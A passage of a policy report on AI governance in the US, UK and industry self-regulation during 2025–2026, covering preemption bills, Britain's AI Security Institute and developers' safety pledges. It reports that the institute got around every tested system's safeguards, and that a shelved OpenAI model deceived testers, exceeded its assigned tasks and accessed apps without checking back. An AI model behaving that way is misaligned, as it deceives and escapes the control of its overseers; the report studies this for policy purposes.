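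Knapp is right about the frontier laws, which share their main definitions and much of their wording. State AI law in general varies more, as Colorado and New York City show. The interstate argument is also a good one for development rules, but it supports replacing state law with a federal law, and the early attempts at preemption offered almost nothing to replace the state laws.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 would have lasted ten years. Republicans had put it into a budget bill and later offered to shorten it to five years. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again that November. This attempt also failed. A president can't override state law by executive order, so the December 2025 order used federal funding as well as lawsuits. It told the Commerce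 Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. That effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in a discussion draft. It would bar states for three years from regulating model development. In return, the largest developers would have federal duties much like California's, and licensed auditors would check them every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would become a permanent regulator with $300 million over three years.

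Unlike auditors in Illinois, the draft's auditors would also assess whether a developer's efforts to reduce catastrophic risk are adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An auditor could therefore question Halden's 98% limit itself.

Bullock considers this the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He particularly values the power it would give federal officials to write detailed rules, including minimum standards for frameworks and audits. He also thinks the government needs to build expertise before a crisis, and he gives an example of what happens without a proper law. On 12 June, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not that was wise, officials had to improvise with powers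 not designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process.

Even so, Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, mainly because of the phrase "specifically regulating". The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" model development, but not laws of general application or rules on what happens after deployment. Rules on development and rules on deployment are hard to separate. For example, if a state requires chatbots to protect children and companies can comply only by retraining their models, the requirement could count as either.

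Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect. He cites a 2012 case on California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it did that in practice. By the same reasoning, the draft might preempt some child-safety laws, and would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The age discrimination claim against the hiring vendor would survive, because it rests on federal law and the draft preempts only state laws.

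Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) acknowledges that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data, a duty similar to the European one. The office defends the preemption as a way to spare start-ups and open-source developers.

Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. He expects the risks to grow, along with political support for stronger state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which the freeze could block. Because Congress struggles to legislate, he fears the country would be stuck indefinitely with rules written for the models of 2026.

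His argument about the breadth of the clause is convincing. "Indefinitely" is less convincing, because the freeze would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, though three years is a very long time in AI. He sensibly proposes preempting only state laws on subjects that the federal law regulates, such as frontier transparency and audits. He also wants protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers that break no law, and a clear penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's findings.

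### After the midterms

On 23 July, without waiting for agreement on the whole draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of it as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would require transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. Its duties are tiered by developer size, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

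In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so in practice Democrats will need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

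Some version of the June trade therefore remains the most likely route to a federal law, since the president wants preemption and Democrats want binding duties. Democrats have less reason to hurry than they did in 2025, because each state frontier law strengthens their bargaining position. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. The New York law and the first parts of the Illinois law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

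## The British position: existing regulators and a government testing institute

British governments have seen little need for general AI rules, so they have avoided the American argument over which legislature should write them. Policymakers have generally held, in words quoted by the IAPP, that "existing sector-specific regulators are best placed to consider the impact on their sector".

The British government relies on existing regulators because the harm AI can do depends on how it is used. In its 2023 white paper, it argued that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop shouldn't face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. Principles are also easier to change than statutes. A regulator can revise its guidance within months, whereas the EU needed a second law to change the dates in its AI Act.

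The case for testing models by agreement is that companies may show more to expert testers who can't punish them. A company that expects a fine has good reason to show officials only what the law requires. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with the safeguards removed, and the reasoning of its automated safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

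That is a good result, and a company under investigation might well have been less forthcoming. But the European Commission has had the power to demand similar access for only four months, so it is too early to say which method officials learn more from.

### Five principles that bind nobody

The white paper asks regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** The system works reliably and resists attack.
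- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People can find out that an organisation uses AI, and roughly how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** The system doesn't discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance.** Somebody identifiable answers for what the system does.
- **Contestability and redress.** People can challenge a harmful decision.

No law requires companies to follow these principles or regulators to apply them. In 2023, the government expected to give regulators a duty to "have due regard" to the principles after a trial period, but Parliament has never passed one. A regulator that wants to act on unfairness or poor security therefore needs a power from another statute, and those powers vary widely.

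Medicine is one of the more strictly regulated sectors. Software that diagnoses patients is a medical device, so its maker must show that it meets safety requirements before selling it. Since June 2025 the maker must also follow a plan for monitoring the device in use and report serious incidents to the medicines regulator, usually within 15 days. These duties are close to what the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. In finance, the regulator has declined to write AI-specific rules, but named senior managers at a bank can be personally liable for failures in their area, including software failures.

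The Online Safety Act covers only some kinds of chatbot. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, many of which appeared on the social network X. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. However, Ofcom said it could not investigate how people made such images in the separate Grok app, because the Act did not cover that kind of chatbot. In February, ministers said they would extend the law to the remaining chatbots.

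The government can fairly say the system worked as intended, because Parliament closed the gap exposed by the Grok images without a general AI statute. But people noticed those images because they were public, and sector regulators will find it much harder to notice a tool whose failures are not publicly visible.

### The hiring tool under British law

The CV-sorting tool from the earlier sections is a good test of the British approach because Britain has no recruitment regulator. Two general regulators share oversight of such tools. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data-protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010.

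Data-protection law places most of the duties on the employer, which decides how to use applicants' information. Before using a tool that scores people, the employer must assess the risks to them in writing, and must review that assessment if the risks change. It must also tell applicants how it uses their data.

Until February 2026, British law barred employers, with a few exceptions, from letting software reject an applicant without any human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows this for most kinds of data, provided that the employer tells applicants about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes health and ethnicity but not age.

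These safeguards apply only if no person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. The recruiter in the European example, who approves 400 rejections in a four-hour morning, has an average of 36 seconds for each applicant. An employer could claim that this counts as meaningful involvement, so the safeguards don't apply. The ICO would have a strong case that it doesn't count, but it would first have to find out how fast the recruiter was working.

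The Equality Act covers the results. In the European sample of 200 rejections, the tool was wrong about 11 of the 60 applicants over 50 (18%) and seven of the other 140 (5%). If age made no difference, the gap between the two rates would have a standard error of:

√(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/60 + 1/140)) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

The 13-point gap is three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An older applicant could claim *indirect discrimination*, the British counterpart of disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that the tool was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, which would be difficult because the tool was turning away people the employer's recruiters wanted. British law is clearer than American law on this point because it expressly protects job applicants as well as employees. It also sets no upper limit on compensation.

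The applicant, however, knows only that she was rejected. She can ask the employer for the data it holds about her, which may include her score, but not for other applicants' scores. By contrast, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, knew that software was the problem because the company's app locked him out after facial-recognition checks failed to match his selfies. The equality commission and a union helped fund his claim of race discrimination, and Uber settled it in 2024.

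| Duty | Status in Britain | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to discriminate against applicants, including through software | Law | The employer, and sometimes the vendor |
| To assess data-protection risks before use, and review them if they change | Law | The employer |
| To offer human review of a fully automated rejection | Law | The employer |
| To consider the tool's effect on equality | Law | Public employers only |
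| To test for bias and keep monitoring results | Guidance | The employer and the vendor |
| To assess the tool before sale, monitor its accuracy afterwards and report serious incidents | None | Nobody |

The duty on public employers can be enforced in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. A council that bought the hiring tool would be in a similar position, but a supermarket would not, because it is not a public employer.

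British government guidance from 2024 recommends repeated testing, but the law does not require vendors to follow it. An employer that discovered the 18% error rate would be unwise to keep using the tool, but would have no general duty to tell a regulator.

The ICO sometimes inspects AI tools itself. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full. This is good evidence that a general regulator can find and fix problems outside its speciality. But the companies had volunteered for the audits, and a few audits can't replace continuous monitoring.

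In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, named recruitment as one of several fields that no regulator comprehensively oversees. One proposed remedy is a single AI regulator. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 that would have created one and required companies using AI to appoint an AI officer. Bills from individual members rarely become law.

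The government responded by coordinating its existing regulators. In 2024 it promised a central team to support them and a register of risks across the economy. Four regulators, including the ICO and Ofcom, planned a shared advice service so that a company could ask a question involving several of them only once. This helps a vendor that wants to know the rules, but it does less for the rejected applicant, because even well-coordinated regulators may have no power to make anyone check the tool's error rate.

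### The AI Security Institute

Sector regulators see AI products, but the government relies on AISI to understand the models underneath them. AI Security Institute describes it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. AISI studies what the most capable models can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the dangers. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would no longer focus on bias, so it isn't much help with the hiring tool.

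AISI is part of the government but is not a regulator. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, both large for a body of its kind. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but that sum covers far more than AISI.

Before releasing a model, developers can give the institute a version to test under an agreement, sometimes with the safeguards removed. After release, the institute can test the product much as a customer would, or continue to use any special access the developer allows. Like CAISI, it can also test any model whose weights are public.

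It tells developers privately about weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and publishes broader findings. Some of them matter a good deal for policy:

- **Open models are catching up.** AISI compared the hacking abilities of models with published weights against those of closed models. The recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.
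- **Safeguards are improving but still fail.** In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a method that worked on a wide range of harmful requests rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.
- **Persuasion has a price in accuracy.** In a study published in *Science*, AISI and its partners had about 77,000 people in the UK discuss politics with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to produce more false claims.

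Officials can use the first finding as a rough timetable. If the gap AISI measured also holds for Mythos, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026, a model that anyone can download would have caught up between August and November. Keeping a dangerous model private therefore probably gives hospitals and banks only a few months to repair their systems.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute "highly effective". They point out that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and drawn talented people into government at lower pay than companies offer. Several other countries' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and ten countries have set up similar bodies. The record supports their praise, but the institute cannot make a developer fix a vulnerability, delay a release or pay a fine. It also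 cannot require developers to give it access to their models.

### Seventeen days without early access

That last weakness showed in practice in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

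Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The administration then reversed its decision, and American developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

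The government could point out that the access was restored and that companies have their own reasons to want it. AISI's testers find faults that a developer would rather fix before criminals find them, and the testing is free. In November, the prime minister again offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, but a developer that doesn't want to know about its model's faults can easily refuse.

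Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to any powerful model before selling it in Britain. Under such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between displeasing the US government and delaying their British launch. They might well have chosen the delay, but at least no untested model would have been on sale in Britain. The law would matter more in the ordinary case, where a developer simply finds testing inconvenient and can't cite a foreign government's objections.

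Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to study how to verify what developers report and to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Both are useful, but private testers also need developers to give them access to models.

Another drawback of relying on goodwill is that officials and companies become close. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to continue chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". People with experience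 in both government and industry are valuable to a small government team, but the public has more reason to worry about such moves when no legal rules govern the relationship.

### The law that Labour promised

Britain still has no frontier AI law, although the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election in July. In that month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the government said it intended to find appropriate legislation for those companies, but it did not announce a bill.

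In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill the next year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers. In early 2025 the government delayed the bill, reportedly to avoid diverging from the new Trump administration. By that summer, ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next King's Speech.

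The King delivered his speech to Parliament on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of which is an AI bill.

The list does include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which is meant to "reduce the burden of unnecessary regulation through innovation". The bill is expected to provide for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company tests a product under supervision while officials relax particular rules. The government proposed such schemes for AI in October 2025. For example, a hospital might test software that does a task the rules reserve for a doctor, while officials monitor the results and can stop the trial.

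Sandboxes are a sensible way to find out whether an old rule still serves a purpose, and regulators learn from them too. But they loosen rules for people who use AI, while Labour had promised stricter rules for the companies that build it.

British law still requires very little of those companies. Suppose that Halden, the invented developer, sold its model only in Britain. It could release the model with safeguards that blocked 88% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, even though it had set itself a minimum of 98%. No AI law would require it to write a safety framework, publish test results or report an incident. If AISI had tested the model, it could only warn Halden and brief ministers.

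The government is waiting partly to protect growth and partly because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and companies could respond to a demanding British law by launching in Britain last. This is a fair objection to a law that goes well beyond those elsewhere, but a poor one to a law modelled on California's. The large developers already write and publish safety frameworks for California, so sending the same documents to a British regulator would cost them almost nothing, and it would give the regulator grounds to act if a company ignored its own rules.

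### Four guardrails and no bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In her September letter, Onwurah asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient after the hack.

By late November, the directors of AISI, the government's testing institute, had warned the prime minister that AI may improve faster than people can learn to supervise it if things continue as they are, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*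 (2026).

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails he set out. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

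Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact". AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He did not announce an AI bill.

In May the government's main promise on regulation was to reduce it, but six months later the prime minister was talking about losing control of the technology. The change in law is much smaller than this change in tone. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the King's Speech, will toughen security rules for essential services, data centres and IT suppliers, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the company that made the model would have no matching duty.

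Burnham could ask Parliament to legislate for two of his guardrails, on openness and outside checking, without waiting for the G20 meetings in Miami or Manchester. California, Illinois and the EU have already put such duties into law in some form, and other governments would be easier to persuade if Britain had already adopted the rules itself. There is a good argument for starting with the G20, because its members include the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there could reach developers that Parliament can't easily regulate. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham himself told the committee that the world couldn't wait that long.

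### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest British initiative came from outside the government. In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, to discuss whether they could agree on shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, held confidential discussions over the autumn and published the result on 4 December, before a reception at Buckingham Palace.

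No law requires anyone to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI, which British newspapers called the "Machina Carta", and no organisation checks whether companies comply. The principles are "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Ditchley's announcement says people from these companies took part and contributed, but doesn't mention signatures. George Osborne, a former chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said there that "we welcome" the principles, which is a weaker commitment than signing them.

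Most of the ten principles are hard to disagree with. One is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another describes AI as "an essential engine of human progress". They also include a demand that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), and developers are to address "potential existential risks".

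The practical implications under each heading are more useful. Under one of them, anyone affected by a very serious decision in a field such as medicine, justice or education could ask a person to reconsider it if AI had played a part, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). British data-protection law already gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a significant decision about them. The principle would go further if companies applied it to decisions in which a person, like the recruiter with 36 seconds for each applicant, merely approves what the software recommends.

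Supporters can reasonably say that a company's public endorsement in front of the King gives journalists and campaigners something to quote back at it later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that the recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The principles do leave those decisions with the companies. Halden could endorse all ten and still release its model at 88%, because none of the headings sets a limit.

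## Whether developers keep safety promises that no law enforces

Defenders and critics of self-governance agree that AI developers will keep easy promises, such as publishing a list of a model's intended uses, but disagree about promises that take time or money. Defenders predict that developers will mostly keep these too, because a company that broke them would lose staff, customers and reputation. Critics predict that a developer will drop such a promise once a rival gains an advantage by ignoring the danger it addresses.

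A developer can break a safety promise, or it can change the promise beforehand to allow what it wants to do. Changing the promise is more honest, but the public loses the same protection.

### Scoring the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the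 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might say little about it because the details would help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores can also be too high. A company could earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignored, and 14 companies scored 100% on watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or images to watermark. The researchers also didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed, so the scores can't show whether the promises changed anything.

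The study is therefore a better measure of what companies can show than of what they do. This still matters because public scrutiny was the only penalty for breaking these commitments, and for nearly half of them, outsiders could not confirm that the companies had kept their word.

The 2024 pledge is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the large American developers did so. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed the pledge. More than a year after the deadline, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's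 *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging both to publish a full framework.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The institute campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risks, and its index is the best-known ranking of developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies completed. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

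Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

These grades reflect reviewers' opinions of a company's practices, not whether the company keeps its promises. A company that promised nothing can fail without breaking a promise, and Anthropic came first a few months after dropping its best-known promise. The grades also depend on who the reviewers are, and several are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety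 controls.

In their most relevant finding, which doesn't depend on grades, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Readers can compare the old and new documents, and the changes are more mixed than that finding suggests.

### What four companies rewrote

Anthropic is the best example for critics of voluntary commitments. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics had predicted almost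 exactly this. Anthropic also changed its strictest security standard, which would protect model weights from foreign governments, from a commitment of its own to a recommendation for the whole industry.

Another reason, according to Anthropic (2026), is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. A promise to pause at a threshold is of little use without a way to tell when a model has reached it.

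Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ones against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025. It also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the revision at first but came to see it more positively. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

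Candour is better than pretence, but anyone who makes this defence concedes the critics' main point, that a company can't be relied on to keep a promise to pause while its rivals carry on. Anthropic has also revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times since February, most recently in July, with version 3.4. Even if most of the changes are small, few outsiders will keep up with a policy that changes about once a month.

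OpenAI loosened its safety framework in 2025 by adding a clause that lets it relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

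Google has mostly tightened its framework. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds that trigger a response before a model could cause severe harm, and stronger protection against theft by its own staff. Another GovAI researcher, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but notes that it doesn't specify who can block a release.

Meta's revised framework makes a vaguer promise, but probably about more models. In version 1.1, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached critical risk and Meta could not reduce that risk. In the corresponding sentence of the 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises only to implement the measures in a table. But the new version applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, rather than those that would "uniquely enable" one, and more models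 should meet that test.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI provided the best evidence for defenders of self-governance in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after this finding and the Hugging Face hack in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and expanded its automated monitoring, which needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

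OpenAI's delay of its Astra model may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay that its closest rival did not, in the situation where critics expect a company to abandon its safety promises. The delay was short, though. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that it might be Critical.

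OpenAI planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. In testing, the new model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, giving up what it had expected to be a large improvement in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

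The decision deserves credit, but it is a poor test of whether companies keep promises that go against their commercial interests. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably meant a delay of weeks. California's law was also in force, and the European Commission had begun asking developers about safety. It is also unclear which promise OpenAI was keeping. The thresholds in its 2025 framework cover a model's capabilities, not its honesty. In August it had promised to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, but it set no measurable limit.

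Employees may have had as much influence as any document. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have followed without the August pause. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so the threat of resignation can make a company keep a promise that no court would enforce. That threat works less well at a company like xAI, where the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

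### Whether companies publish more when the law requires it

Safety reports on new models offer a rough way to compare how developers behaved before and after the new laws. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would report on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report, which it calls a model card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Critics were already accusing OpenAI of publishing safety reports late, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish a model card.

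Since January 2026, California law has required a report by the day a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra appeared on release day. But OpenAI had also published a system card for ChatGPT agent by release day in July 2025, when no law required it, so the GPT-6 Astra report is weak evidence that the law changed what OpenAI does.

The frameworks are better evidence. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, and so does companies' poor compliance with Europe's training-data rule before the Commission could impose fines. But both sets of evidence concern what companies publish, and show much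 less about whether they test their models more carefully.

The laws have also led some companies to write two sets of promises. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. California penalises a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a company with two documents can probably weaken a promise in the voluntary one without changing what the Attorney General can enforce. Google has so far kept a single framework, which makes it easier to hold the company to its promises.

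A company that writes its own safety rules can benefit from writing them unclearly, since it will usually be the first to interpret them. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

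### What a broken promise costs

Suppose that Halden, the invented developer, has annual revenue of $20 billion and needs a month to improve its safeguards from an 88% block rate to its own minimum of 98%. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it a month early would bring in:

($20 billion ÷ 12) × 0.10 ≈ $167 million

The EU's 3% maximum would come to $600 million for Halden. The expected fine is the maximum multiplied by the chance that a regulator discovers the breach and imposes it:

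| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Expected fine at a 50% chance | Chance needed to outweigh $167 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million | 28% |
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | Impossible |
| Joint Commitment | $0 | $0 | $0 | Impossible |

The European fine grows with revenue, so the 28% would be the same for any company with turnover above €500 million. California's fine is fixed, so it matters less to larger companies, and the state would have to prove 167 violations to cancel Halden's gain. Even a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for these penalties, would gain about $4 million from the extra month.

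The result depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the model raised sales by only 1%, the gain would be $17 million, and a 3% chance of the maximum European fine would outweigh it. California's fine would still be too small. The temptation is also weaker because extra sales are not all profit, though the fact that regulators seldom impose the maximum fine makes it stronger.

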